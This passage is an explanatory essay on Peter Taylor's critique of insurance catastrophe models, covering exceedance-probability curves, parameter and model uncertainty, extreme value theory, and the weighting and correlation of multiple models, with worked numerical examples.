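# Peter Taylor on model risk and the limits of quantifying extreme events

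## Peter Taylor, catastrophe models and the loss curve

Peter Taylor is a specialist in insurance risk who has written about how much insurers should trust the computer models they use to estimate losses from rare disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. These catastrophe models simulate many possible disasters and estimate the losses each would cause to a given set of insured properties. Their main output is a curve that relates the size of a loss to its probability. Taylor thinks the models are worth having but that the curve leaves out much of the risk.

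Taylor holds an Oxford doctorate in the foundations of quantum theory and worked for 25 years in the Lloyd's insurance market in London. He managed IT and loss-modelling departments there and was a director of broking and underwriting companies, according to the speaker biographies for the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. By then he was a research associate of the institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity as a whole, and was still consulting in the City of London.

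Taylor summarised his conference talk for the programme in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, and the talk became a chapter in the institute's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* the same year. He also organised a seminar series on risk at Oxford in 2008, spoke regularly at insurance conferences, and in 2012 wrote a chapter on measuring risk for a handbook of risk theory. That November he addressed the Casualty Actuarial Society, a body for actuaries in property and liability insurance. He was technical director of the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework when it launched in January 2014. Oasis is a not-for-profit platform for building and running catastrophe models, and 21 insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and brokers owned it at the launch. Taylor told Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, that Oasis "reveals the uncertainties in pricing and capital adequacy", including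 those that arise inside the calculations.

### Why past claims are not enough

Insurers price most policies from past claims. Taylor's 2008 chapter, *Catastrophes and insurance*, gives the example of a house that would cost £500,000 to rebuild, with contents worth £100,000. The underwriter, who decides what to charge for a risk, starts from how often similar houses in similar places have suffered losses. That might give a rate of 0.1% on the building and 0.5% on the contents, or £500 for each. A rate of 0.1% amounts to expecting total destruction once in a thousand years. No insurer has records of one house for that long, but a few years of records on thousands of houses are nearly as useful, provided that losses to different houses are independent.

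An earthquake hits a whole street at once, so insuring more of its houses adds to the loss instead of averaging it out. Accurate pricing depends on how many earthquakes the insurer has seen, however many houses it covers. Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party*, a survey for actuaries from which Taylor takes his outline of the models, warn against using ten years of claims to price a fault that moves once a century. If the annual chance of an earthquake is 1%, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90%. An insurer that relied on ten years of claims could not arrive at the right price. After ten quiet years it would charge nothing, and after a decade with one earthquake it would assume a rate of one in ten, which is ten times too high. A century of records would help less than one might hope, since 37%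 of centuries would also contain no earthquake, and the buildings would change over that time.

Before catastrophe models, according to Taylor, insurers largely guessed, based on their market share of the worst losses on record. The first commercial models appeared in the late 1980s and caught on slowly, partly because they predicted losses far larger than any on record. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew striking Florida in 1992, the modelling firm AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, and they eventually reached $15.5 billion. The storm made eleven insurers insolvent, according to Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025) in *Catastrophe Risk*, a guide for the International Actuarial Association. Fulcher and colleagues write that the modelled estimates for Andrew were inaccurate, but that the storm showed losses on the scale the models predicted were possible.

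### From a storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model replaces the missing claims with simulated ones. Suppose an insurer covers a wooden house on the Florida coast that would cost $400,000 to replace.

The modeller first builds an event set, a catalogue of hurricanes, most of which have never happened. Each has a track, a strength and an annual frequency. A simulation of 10,000 years is common, according to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*. It generates 10,000 versions of a year under present conditions, rather than a reconstruction of the past 10,000 years.

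For each storm, the model calculates the hazard at every site. For wind, this might be the strongest three-second gust at each point on a grid, which the model finds by moving the storm forward in steps of perhaps 15 minutes and allowing for terrain and the roughness of the ground. The model then looks up the house's location, age, construction, use and value in the insurer's exposure data. A vulnerability curve converts the gust into an average damage ratio, say 15% for a house of this type, which comes to $60,000. Two similar houses side by side can suffer quite different damage in the same wind, so the model attaches a spread of possible damage to that average. Finally, it applies the policy terms. If the damage is $60,000 and the owner bears the first $20,000, the insurer pays $40,000.

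The insurer's loss from that one storm is the sum of the payments on all policies, and an event loss table lists this loss for every storm. The insurer supplies the exposure data and the policy terms, while the modelling firm supplies the events, the hazard and the vulnerability curves. Fulcher and colleagues note that users often find the vulnerability curves opaque.

### Reading a loss curve

An exceedance probability (EP) curve gives, for each size of loss, the chance that a year will reach or exceed it. The easiest way to see where it comes from is to sort some simulated years. Imagine a run of 500 years in which these six were the worst:

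| Simulated year | Losses from each event ($m) | Largest loss ($m) | Year's total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 37 | 60 and 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 451 | 45 and 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 118 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 304 | 20 and 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 89 | 19 and 14 | 19 | 33 |

In the other 494 years, no event costs more than $15m and no year totals more than $25m. Five of the 500 years, or 1%, contain an event of $20m or more, so $20m is the 1-in-100 loss, which happens to be the figure Taylor uses in his own illustration. The return period is one divided by the annual chance, here 100 years. Despite its name, it doesn't describe a schedule. If the model treats years as independent, a loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of happening next year even if it happened this year.

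Ranking the years by their largest event gives the occurrence curve. Ranking them by their total gives the aggregate curve, and the order changes:

| Annual chance | Return period (years) | Occurrence loss ($m) | Aggregate loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.4% | 250 | 60 | 85 |
| 0.6% | 167 | 45 | 75 |
| 0.8% | 125 | 30 | 38 |
| 1.0% | 100 | 20 | 33 |
| 1.2% | 83 | 19 | 30 |

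The aggregate loss is never smaller than the occurrence loss, because a year's total includes its largest event. An insurer needs the occurrence curve when buying reinsurance that pays out per disaster, and the aggregate curve when asking whether it will survive the year. When Taylor wrote his chapter, the British regulator required insurers to hold capital against a 1-in-200 year. The loss at a stated probability like this is called Value at Risk (VaR), and in the table the 1-in-200 VaR is between $75m and $85m. Only two or three simulated years determine this figure, which is one reason real runs are much longer.

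Modelling firms do not all go by way of simulated years. Taylor explains that AIR did, while its competitor RMS treated each event as arriving independently at its own average rate. With that assumption a formula gives the occurrence curve directly. If Λ(x) is the sum of the annual rates of all events that cost at least x, then

P(largest loss in the year ≥ x) = 1 − e^(−Λ(x)).

If events with losses of $20m or more have a combined rate of 0.01 a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is just under 1%. Taylor thought AIR's method was more general and conceptually simpler, because its simulated years can contain events that depend on one another.

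### Chance, parameters and structure

A single hurricane example can distinguish several ways a curve like this can mislead. Suppose a model estimates that major hurricanes hit a stretch of coast once every 50 years on average, and that each has a 50% chance of costing the insurer $20m or more. A loss of $20m or more is then roughly a 1-in-100-year event.

Process uncertainty is the chance variation that would remain even if the model and all its numbers were correct, like the risk a casino runs. The coast should see two major hurricanes a century on average, but there is a 14% chance that it sees none in a given century and another 14% chance that it sees four or more.

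Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers used in a model. Suppose the modeller estimated the rate from 150 years of records containing three major hurricanes. The probability of exactly three is 22% if the true rate is one in 50 years, 13% if it is one in 100 and 9% if it is one in 25, so the record is only weak evidence against either of the last two rates. The $20m loss has a return period of about 200 years at the lower of those two rates and about 50 years at the higher.

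Model risk is the risk that a model's structure is wrong or unsuited to its use. The example assumes that hurricanes arrive independently at a steady rate, but Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades. Fulcher and colleagues report that until 2006 the models simulated storms from long-term average frequencies. The 2004 and 2005 seasons persuaded both modellers and users that this was no longer adequate. If storms cluster, the same average rate produces more years with no storms and more years with several, a pattern the original model cannot reproduce whatever rate it uses.

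Actuaries use much the same division. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, another guide for the International Actuarial Association, Gutterman (2017) considers the distinction between process risk and parameter and model risk more practical than the economist Frank Knight's older distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty.

Taylor's chapter uses "process risk" inconsistently. He first applies the term to the existence of many possible parameterisations of a model, which is parameter uncertainty. A few pages later he writes that process risk is the only risk in a game of chance, which is the standard meaning. He then returns to the first meaning when he proposes to deal with process risk by varying the assumptions about damage and cost. His argument still holds, because such sensitivity tests examine parameter uncertainty whatever one calls them, but a reader who applies the standard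 definition throughout will think he is recommending them as a way to deal with pure chance.

### The third dimension

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out the older idea of risk behind the chapter in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Listing the scenarios with their probabilities and damages, then adding up the probabilities starting from the worst, gives a risk curve, which is in substance an EP curve. They object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence because it equates a rare calamity with a frequent nuisance. They write that a single number "is not a big enough concept", and then say the same of a single curve.

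Their reason is that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. To give the question a precise meaning, they imagine repeating the same course of action many times and counting how often each level of damage occurs. This would give a definite frequency, but nobody knows it in advance, so the analyst puts a probability distribution over it, and the single curve becomes a family of curves. In the hurricane example, the family might give a $20m loss an annual frequency of 0.5% on the low curve, 1% on the middle curve and 2% on the 90th-percentile curve. The analyst is then 90% confident that such losses come no more often than once in 50 years on average.

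One can always average the family of curves into a single curve, and Kaplan and Garrick point out that their fuller definition includes the simpler one in this way. The average does not show how far apart the curves were.

Ted Yellman of Boeing came to a similar view through his work on aircraft safety. *The Three Facets of Risk* (Yellman, 2000) lists the facets as the expected loss, the variability of losses, and uncertainty about the accuracy of the mental models that predict them. Taylor quotes this definition at the start of his discussion and settles on three dimensions of his own: chance, loss and uncertainty. The lists differ slightly. Yellman's expected loss and variability can both be calculated from one aggregate EP curve, and Kaplan and Garrick's original triplet includes the scenario, which Taylor drops. But chance and loss are the two axes of the curve, and all three lists add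 uncertainty about where it should run.

Taylor thinks underwriters have long included this doubt in their prices without drawing it on the curve. He cites a saying among catastrophe reinsurers that "nothing is less than one on line". It means that nobody should charge less than 1% of the limit for a high layer, however unlikely the model makes a loss. A layer is a slice of loss that an insurer covers from a starting amount up to a limit. If a model gives a $10m layer a 1-in-500 chance of a total loss each year and no chance of a partial one, the expected cost is $20,000 a year, but the minimum price under the rule is $100,000. Some of the difference pays for expenses and capital, but Taylor's point is that uncertainty dominates the price in the extreme tail, where losses are rare and very large. The saying is evidence that underwriters distrust the far end of the curve, but not that 1% is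 the right allowance for their distrust.

Taylor nonetheless considers the models essential for anyone who insures catastrophes, and credits them with bringing many natural perils "to within an order of magnitude". Taken literally, that would let a modelled loss of $20m stand for a true loss as low as $2m or as high as $200m. He gives no calculation to support the phrase, which is best read as a comparison with the guesswork that came before. He objects that the EP curve misses "many of the most important aspects of uncertainty", and in *Five Challenges in Outcome Space* (Taylor, 2012) he asks the actuaries whether the curve is really a line or a band. He expects the technique to fall short altogether for emerging global risks such as those from biotechnology.

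The principle is no longer controversial among actuaries. Clark and colleagues list among their main findings that model uncertainty is unavoidable. In 2008 Taylor expected more resistance to putting the principle into practice. He thought modellers might not want to give up the certainty of a single line, and underwriters might find explicit doubt uncomfortable to work with. Regulators also had a reason to prefer the clean curve, since a blurred one could leave insurers more room to argue.

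## Uncertainty within a single model

Drawing the curve as a band would change little if the doubt fell mainly on small, frequent losses. Taylor thinks it falls mainly on the large ones. He makes the argument in pieces, partly in the 2008 chapter and partly in the 2012 slides, and it comes to this:

1. The inputs of a catastrophe model, such as event frequencies, damage ratios and building details, are uncertain.
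2. The resulting spread in modelled losses grows with the return period.
3. Insurers and regulators set capital from losses with long return periods.
4. So a single curve gives false precision where insurers rely on it most.

Actuaries would accept most of this, but the claim that the spread grows needs evidence. Clark and colleagues report that American insurers read their curves at the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses, and European insurers more often at the 1-in-200 loss. They add that useful data for such long return periods are hard to obtain even for the best-recorded perils.

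### How the spread grows

Taylor showed the actuaries four charts of modelled losses, one for each of four return periods:

| Return period (years) | Plotted losses ($m) | Width ($m) | Width as a share of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 to 178 | 18 | 11% |
| 100 | 209 to 247 | 38 | 17% |
| 250 | 226 to 282 | 56 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 240 to 388 | 148 | 47% |

These figures are the ends of the chart axes, not confidence intervals, and a few outliers could have stretched the widest range. But the ranges overlap. A loss of $245m falls within the ranges for 100, 250 and 1,000 years, though near the edge of two. Taylor also lists assumptions that could move the whole curve, including how easily buildings are damaged, whether events cluster, and how much repair costs rise after a large disaster.

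The charts probably understate the uncertainty. Their 100-year losses all lie within about 8% of the midpoint. Miller (1999), in *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization*, estimated how much uncertainty comes from the shortness of the hurricane record alone. He used a bootstrap, which generates many artificial records from a fitted model and measures how much the results vary between them. His employer, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2011), gives the resulting 90% confidence bounds as 50% to 250% of the point estimate, or $50m to $250m for a modelled loss of $100m. Miller compared this uncertainty with the yearly swings in corporate bond default rates, a risk investors already accept, and found that the swings were larger.

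Two later studies also find that uncertainty is concentrated in the tail. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) calculates a range that should contain a future disaster loss with 95% probability if the loss passes a certain threshold. The width of the range grows from about €32 billion to €161 billion as the threshold becomes more extreme, though some of that width is process uncertainty. In *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance*, Karimi, Salavati and Shokrollahi (2026) used a synthetic portfolio to vary how disasters depend on one another while keeping the loss distribution for each peril the same. Prices for the central layers changed little, but results for the far tail and the high layers differed materially.

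### What a century of records can settle

Experience narrows the band only slowly. Suppose two modellers disagree about whether a disaster has an annual chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, and then a century passes without one. The probability of such a century is 37% if the first modeller is right, as in the earthquake example, and 61% (0.995 to the power of 100) if the second is. Someone who began with even odds should now give the second modeller a 62% chance of being right. Raising those odds to 20 to 1 would take almost 600 years without a disaster.

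A century with exactly one disaster settles even less. Its probability is 37% on the first view and 30% on the second.

Modellers still have to use the records they have. Lamb, Haylock and colleagues (2025), in *Using an ensemble of flood catastrophe models*, describe how modellers usually adjust uncertain parameters until the modelled losses match past ones, and call the short historical record a major limitation. To study its effects, they take many versions of one flood model, generate a short artificial loss history from one of them, and use that history to choose among the versions.

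A few years of data can greatly change an estimated return period. Record 24-hour rainfalls hit Cumbria, in north-west England, in November 2009 and December 2015. *The effect of depth‐duration‐frequency model recalibration on rainfall return period estimates* (2021) reports that the standard national model gave each a return period of about 1,000 years. When the researchers refitted the model with local gauge data from 2006 to 2016, including both storms, the estimates fell to about 140 years each. These may be too low, because refitting a model in response to two disasters can overshoot.

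### Three cases with the same 1-in-200 loss

Taylor presents the spread as a puzzle with three cases, plotted on a chart that runs from $60m to $180m. Each has a 1-in-200 annual loss of $100m, but the uncertainty around that figure differs. He asks how likely these losses are and how much capital the insurer should hold.

A simplified version shows why the answer need not be $100m each time. Assume that every extra $20m of loss halves the annual chance of reaching it, and that the insurer is unsure only about where the true 1-in-200 loss lies:

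| True 1-in-200 loss | Annual chance of losing more than $100m | Capital that losses exceed once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100m for certain | 1 in 200 | $100m |
| $80m or $120m, equally likely | 1 in 160 | $106m |
| $60m or $140m, equally likely | 1 in 94 | $122m |

In the last row, the chance of losing more than $100m is 1 in 800 if the true figure is $60m and 1 in 50 if it is $140m. The average is slightly more than 1 in 100. An underestimate adds far more risk than an overestimate of the same size removes.

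Taylor suggests two ways of allowing for this uncertainty. One is to use a confidence range. An insurer in the last row would need $140m to be sure of covering the true 1-in-200 loss. The other is to express the uncertainty as contingent capital, which usually means money an insurer arranges in advance and draws on only if things go badly. The insurer might hold $100m and arrange access to another $22m or $40m, depending on how cautious it wanted to be.

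An actuary could reply that the puzzle arises only when the insurer ignores its own doubts. Once it averages over them, it gets a single figure, $122m, and needs no band. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single curve must understate the risk. But the $122m depends on giving even odds to $60m and $140m, and the records seldom determine those odds. If the insurer gave the higher figure only a 25% chance, it would get $105m. A regulator who saw only the final number could not tell how much it depended on the choice of odds.

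### Undamaged houses and ruined ones

Taylor also thinks modellers often choose a probability distribution for the spread around average damage because it is convenient. Damage must lie between 0% and 100% of a building's value, and the usual choice is the beta distribution, a smooth curve with two parameters that is easy to use in a spreadsheet. According to his chapter, RMS represented damage this way.

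Taylor compares losses calculated from a beta distribution with losses calculated from an empirical one. The insured layer pays up to 100 after the first 25, and its terms suggest that the figures are in thousands of dollars:

| | Beta | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 48 | 48 |
| Standard deviation | 29 | 38 |
| 1-in-20 loss | 102 | 120 |
| Mean loss to the layer | 26 | 27 |
| Standard deviation for the layer | 26 | 31 |
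| 1-in-20 loss to the layer | 77 | 95 |

The average is almost the same with the beta and empirical distributions, but the 1-in-20 loss is 18% higher with the empirical one, and 23% higher for the layer. Taylor concludes that the beta understates severity.

Taylor is right about this beta, but its smooth shape may not be the main reason for the error. Both calculations treat damage to different buildings as uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the total depends only on the individual buildings' standard deviations. A beta distribution could have matched those, but this one evidently did not. In both columns the 1-in-20 loss is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a beta with the right standard deviation would probably have closed most of the gap. Testing the fit of any such formula against a full simulation, as Taylor advises, would catch this error.

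A beta distribution cannot give a positive probability to exactly no damage or exactly total loss. Taylor illustrates this with a survey of homes after Hurricane Ike, which struck near Galveston, Texas, in September 2008. Of 10,150 homes in the town of La Porte, 28.9% were undamaged, 66.4% had minor damage and 4.7% had major damage, a category that included total collapse.

Averaging damage over such a town can understate what an insurer pays when policies have a deductible, the part of a loss that the owner bears. Suppose every home is worth $200,000, minor damage costs $10,000, major damage costs $100,000, and the deductible is $10,000. The average damage is $11,340. If the model subtracts the deductible from that average, the insurer's estimated payment is $1,340 per home, or $13.6m in all. In fact the insurer would pay nothing on homes with minor or no damage and $90,000 on each of about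 477 homes with major damage, for a total of $42.9m, more than three times the estimate.

This example counts against using averages, but less strongly against using a smooth distribution. A beta distribution that gave plenty of probability to damage close to zero would do almost as well, because with a deductible the insurer pays nothing for a $50 loss, just as it pays nothing for no loss. La Porte's homes also may not all have faced the same wind, so some of the variation in the survey may come from the hazard.

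Oasis, the platform on which Taylor worked, assumes no formula for damage. Oasis LMF explains that it divides the possible damage into bins and gives each a probability, with separate bins for exactly no damage and exactly total damage. It then combines the uncertainty about the hazard with the uncertainty about the damage. Take a house with a 60% chance of moderate wind and a 40% chance of strong wind:

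| Damage | In moderate wind | In strong wind | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Partial, up to 20% of value | 59% | 80% | 67.4% |
| Total | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |

The combined chance of no damage is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%. Oasis then draws random numbers between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.15 falls in the first 28%, so the house is undamaged. A draw of 0.617 falls halfway through the partial bin, which means 10% damage, or $20,000 on a $200,000 house. A draw of 0.97 means total loss. Oasis applies the policy terms to each sampled loss before adding the losses, which avoids the error in the La Porte example.

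Somebody still has to decide the probabilities in the bins. Insurers have given modellers claims data for a few regions, such as Florida, but Clark and colleagues note that there are thousands of damage functions for different kinds of building, most of them based on expert judgement.

In *Towards global sensitivity analysis of large-scale flood loss models*, Pianosi, Sarailidis and colleagues (2026) ran JBA Risk Management's commercial flood model for the Rhine basin 400 times, varying the value of the buildings, the frequency of the floods, the return periods of the flood maps and the damage ratio at each depth. For water between 1 and 1.7 metres deep, the damage ratio could range from 1% to 30%. Damage ratios were the largest source of uncertainty in the average annual loss almost everywhere. Flood frequency dominated in as many districts as damage ratios only after the researchers halved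 the ranges for damage.

For losses with return periods of 10 or 20 years, the main source of uncertainty was either damage ratios or flood frequencies, depending on the district. At longer return periods, damage ratios were the main source in more places. Pianosi and colleagues explain that a large flood leaves many buildings under similar depths of water, so local peculiarities matter less. The result identifies the main source of uncertainty in the tail, but it does not show that total uncertainty grows there. The experiment also varied the average damage at each depth, not the spread around the average that concerns Taylor. But the researchers share his worry, and warn that if averages oversimplify real damage, better averages would make the model more precise without making it more accurate.

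### Extreme value theory

Despite all this, Taylor points out that the far tail need not be the least predictable part of the curve. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, the tails of many different systems behave in regular ways. The Dutch used tide levels recorded since 1880 to set their dikes at a height the sea should exceed once in 10,000 years. Before Hurricane Katrina, most of the dikes around New Orleans met only a 1-in-30-year standard. Taylor adds that tides, rainfall, wind and large insurance losses appear to follow power laws, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by the same factor.

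The theory's central result concerns the largest value in a long run of observations, such as the highest tide of the year. Under fairly general conditions its distribution approaches

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail. The formula removes much of the freedom to draw the tail as one likes, but the modeller still has to estimate three numbers, and small errors in ξ matter more the further out one goes. With μ at $50m and σ at $10m, the 10-year loss is $73m if ξ is zero and $78m if it is 0.2. The 200-year loss is $103m or $144m, and the 10,000-year loss is $142m or $315m.

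Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, tested how this affects estimates from short records. They simulated many sets of 50 annual values from the distribution above, fitted the same distribution to each set by maximum likelihood, the standard method, and estimated the 200-year level from the fit. New values exceeded that level in more than 1 in 100 simulated years, over twice as often as they should. The theory was exactly true in this experiment, so the whole error came from treating the estimated parameters as correct. An insurer that set its capital this way would be in the third case of Taylor's puzzle. Jewson and colleagues found that averaging over the possible parameter values with Bayesian methods greatly reduced the error.

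Jewson and colleagues note further problems with real data. The weather has seasons, trends and swings lasting several years, so annual maxima do not all come from one stable distribution. A single year may also contain too few independent observations for the formula to be a good approximation. Taylor's chapter gives wildfires as an example of unstable conditions. They follow a power law in several parts of the world, but in southern California, putting out small fires appears to have made the large ones more severe.

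The Dutch tides come closer to what the theory needs, with a long record of one physical quantity, but an insurer also has to know whether the dikes will hold. Černá and Jones (2015), in *Cat Models*, describe a Dutch storm-surge model that assumed flooding once in 500 years for one ring of dikes, on the advice of local experts. Other experts' estimates ranged from once in 1,000 years to once in 200, and using them changed the results by −50% to +150%. The assumed flood frequency changes by the same percentages, so any error in that one judgement changes the modelled loss in the same proportion.

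## Model risk when models disagree or share an error

Varying the numbers inside one model cannot expose a mistake in its structure. An insurer needs a second model to do that, preferably from people who made different choices. In his 2008 chapter, Taylor describes running several models and seeing how far the results spread as the common way of dealing with model risk. Suppose models A, B and C estimate the annual chance of a loss of $100m or more at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. An underwriter who had bought only model B would have no reason to suspect that another supplier's model could have halved or doubled the estimate.

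The underwriter still has to quote one price. They can adjust the preferred model's result for its perceived weaknesses, but Taylor considers this largely subjective. He proposes a more systematic method, in which each model is given a weight and the EP curves are combined into one.

### Combining the curves

If model i gives a probability Pᵢ(x) that the year's loss reaches x, and the insurer gives that model a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined probability is

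P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x).

Taylor calls the result a "convolution", but it is a mixture. A convolution gives the distribution of a sum, such as hurricane losses plus earthquake losses. Convolving two models of the same hurricanes would count the hurricanes twice. A mixture treats the models as alternative descriptions of the same losses, and each model's weight as the probability that the model is right.

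In his 2012 slides, Taylor illustrates the weighting with two sets of figures, 80/10/10 and 50/30/20, presumably before and after some new evidence. Applied to models A, B and C, they give these results:

| Weights on A, B and C | Annual chance of $100m or more | Return period (years) | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0.5% | 200 | $100m |
| 80/10/10 | 0.7% | 143 | $110m |
| 50/30/20 | 0.95% | 105 | $119m |

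The last column again assumes that the chance of reaching a given loss halves with every extra $20m. The result also depends on what the insurer averages. The three models' 1-in-200 losses are $100m, $120m and $140m, and averaging these with the 50/30/20 weights gives $114m, instead of the $119m from averaging the models' probabilities.

The most pessimistic model, C, has more influence than its weight suggests. With weights of 80/10/10, it contributes 0.2 of the 0.7 percentage points. Its share grows for larger losses if its tail is fatter than the others'. For a loss to which the models give chances of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5%, the combined chance is 0.063%, and model C contributes almost four-fifths of it. The result then depends heavily on whether C should have a weight of 10% or 5%, and the insurer has hardly any evidence to decide that.

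### Where the weights come from

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the weights. Multiply each model's old weight by the probability that the model gave to what then happened, and rescale the results to add up to 1. To move from 80/10/10 to 50/30/20, the evidence must be 4.8 times as probable under model B as under model A, and 3.2 times as probable under C as under A. Taylor does not specify any evidence, but one can work out what the insurer's own losses would have to look like:

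| Years with a loss of $100m or more | A | B | C | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.70% |
| None in a century | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.57% |
| One in a century | 79% | 12% | 9% | 0.69% |
| Next year | 57% | 14% | 29% | 1.00% |
| Five in 385 years | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.95% |

So Taylor's shift would take almost four centuries of large losses. A single loss next year would raise the combined chance by over 40%, but 99 quiet years would then bring it back to where it started.

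Other evidence arrives faster, because smaller losses are more common and engineers can compare a model's damage estimates with surveys after a storm. This is only indirect evidence about the tail, since a model that does well on $5m storms may still be wrong about $100m ones.

Modelling firms already face the same difficulty inside their products. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, explains that firms usually weight models by how well each would have predicted past events. RMS, for example, has combined 13 models to produce its preferred estimate of how often hurricanes make landfall. Bradley objects that the standard database of hurricanes hitting the American Atlantic coast has only about 300 storms, a third of them major, so the test barely distinguishes between the models. There are also so many ways to score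 the models that almost any reasonable answer could rank first under one of those methods. And since the firms' averages still differ, the insurer ends up with several curves.

Bradley also argues that averaging makes sense only under narrow conditions, such as when the models have similar structures. This would be a problem for Taylor, who wants to combine models because their structures may be wrong in different ways. A Bayesian can reject this restriction and average models however much they differ, provided that one of them is true and each weight is the probability that its model is the true one. But nobody thinks that any catastrophe model is exactly true, so it is unclear what an 80% weight is a probability of.

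### What an average conceals

Even with perfect weights, one averaged curve would not be enough for every decision. Three models that all gave a chance of 0.95% would produce the same average as A, B and C with weights of 50/30/20. Whether the models agree does not affect the expected number of large losses next year, but it does affect the probability of two or more years with large losses in the next ten. An insurer that treats each year as an independent 0.95% chance will calculate that probability as 0.39%. If it calculates the probability separately under each model and then averages the results, it gets 0.51%, almost a third more. If model C is right, it will be right every year, and the averaged curve does not show this. The same applies to an insurer that uses one model for ten separate regions.

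The insurer might also dislike disagreement between models for its own sake. Taylor's slides cite work by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji on such decisions. Their rule calculates the expected result under each model, then gives bad results extra influence before averaging. The insurer must still assign a weight to every model.

Bradley offers a method that doesn't require exact weights. It builds on the economist Brian Hill's work on confidence and on Bradley's research with Joe Roussos, Roman Frigg and Tom Philp. Scientists first arrange the candidate probability distributions in nested sets. The smallest set contains the best-supported distributions and gives precise estimates that deserve little confidence. Larger sets give less precise estimates that deserve more confidence. For example, someone might have low confidence that the chance of a flood is 25%, but medium confidence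 that it is between 20% and 30%.

The insurer then decides how much confidence the decision requires, which depends on its caution and on what is at stake. It takes the smallest set that provides this much confidence and holds enough capital to satisfy its chosen limit on the probability of ruin under every distribution in the set:

capital = the smallest x such that Pᵢ(loss > x) ≤ κ for every i in the set,

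where κ is the limit, say 1 in 200. If model A has the best support, followed by B and then C, a low-stakes decision might rest on A alone and require $100m. A more important one might include B and require $120m, and one that needed all three would require $140m. Prices work in the same way. The insurer calculates a price under each distribution in the set and charges at least the highest.

An insurer should therefore charge more for a poorly understood risk than for a well understood one, even if the best estimates are identical. Bradley compares earthquakes in Pakistan with hurricanes in Florida. Insurers can also gain by passing risk to firms that worry less about disagreement between models. He imagines an insurer that considers three curves and needs about $10m to keep its probability of ruin below 0.2%. A reinsurer content with one of those curves would need only $8m for the same risk,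 so both firms could gain from a deal.

A barely credible model can change the result much more under Bradley's method than in the mixture. Suppose such a model, D, gives the $100m loss a chance of 4%. Adding it to the 50/30/20 mixture with a weight of 1% raises the 1-in-200 loss by less than $1m. Under his rule, D raises the capital from $140m to $160m if the decision calls for enough confidence to include it, and otherwise has no effect. Bradley warns that considering every reasonable model could make prices and capital commercially unviable. Somebody therefore has to decide which models to leave out of the sets. Ranking models into a few groups is easier to defend than choosing between weights of 10% and 5%, but it is still a judgement that scientists have to make from the same short records.

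### Models that share an error

Both methods assume that an additional model adds information. If the insurer gives A, B and C equal weights, the combined chance of a $100m loss is 1.17%. If a fourth supplier then sells a lightly modified copy of C, equal weighting raises the chance to 1.38%, although the copy adds no new information about hurricanes.

Partial copying is harder to spot. If the models' errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces the typical error to

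√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

of its original size. Three models with independent errors reduce it to 58%. With a correlation of 0.8, three models reduce it only to 93%, and a hundred would reduce it to 90%.

Catastrophe modellers draw on the same storm records and much of the same science, so some correlation between their models is inevitable. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper from the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, treats this as a central concern. The working party brought together Oxford researchers, including some from the Future of Humanity Institute, and people from the industry, and was organised with the Lloyd's insurer Amlin. Taylor is not listed as a contributor. The paper argues that models fitted to the same history will have correlated errors, and that models which differ in many other ways may still make the same wrong prediction about the tail.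 It cites a discouraging precedent from computing, where engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs, but independent programmers turned out to make similar mistakes in the same places.

The working party nonetheless favours diversity, and cites machine-learning evidence that combined predictions usually beat single ones, with most of the gain coming from the first few models. It also designed a scorecard for insurers to rate their contribution to systemic risk, meaning risk from the way parts of a system interact. Model diversity counts for 14 of the 100 points. It is measured by entropy, scaled from 0 when one model determines everything to 1 when all models have equal influence. Taylor's weights of 80/10/10 would score 0.58, and 50/30/20 would score 0.94. But three near-copies with equal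 weights would score 1, so the measure is better at detecting reliance on one product than reliance on one underlying idea. The working party describes the scorecard as a rough aid and advises against using it for regulation.

### An industry with one model

An error in a popular model can hit many insurers at once. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) tested how much this matters. Their simulated firms insure up to 20,000 properties in four regions, each of which suffers a catastrophe about once every 33 years. Every firm uses one of four risk models to decide how much business its capital can support. Each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, by a factor of two. Since the regions are otherwise alike, the models are equally good and differ only in which region's risk they underestimate.

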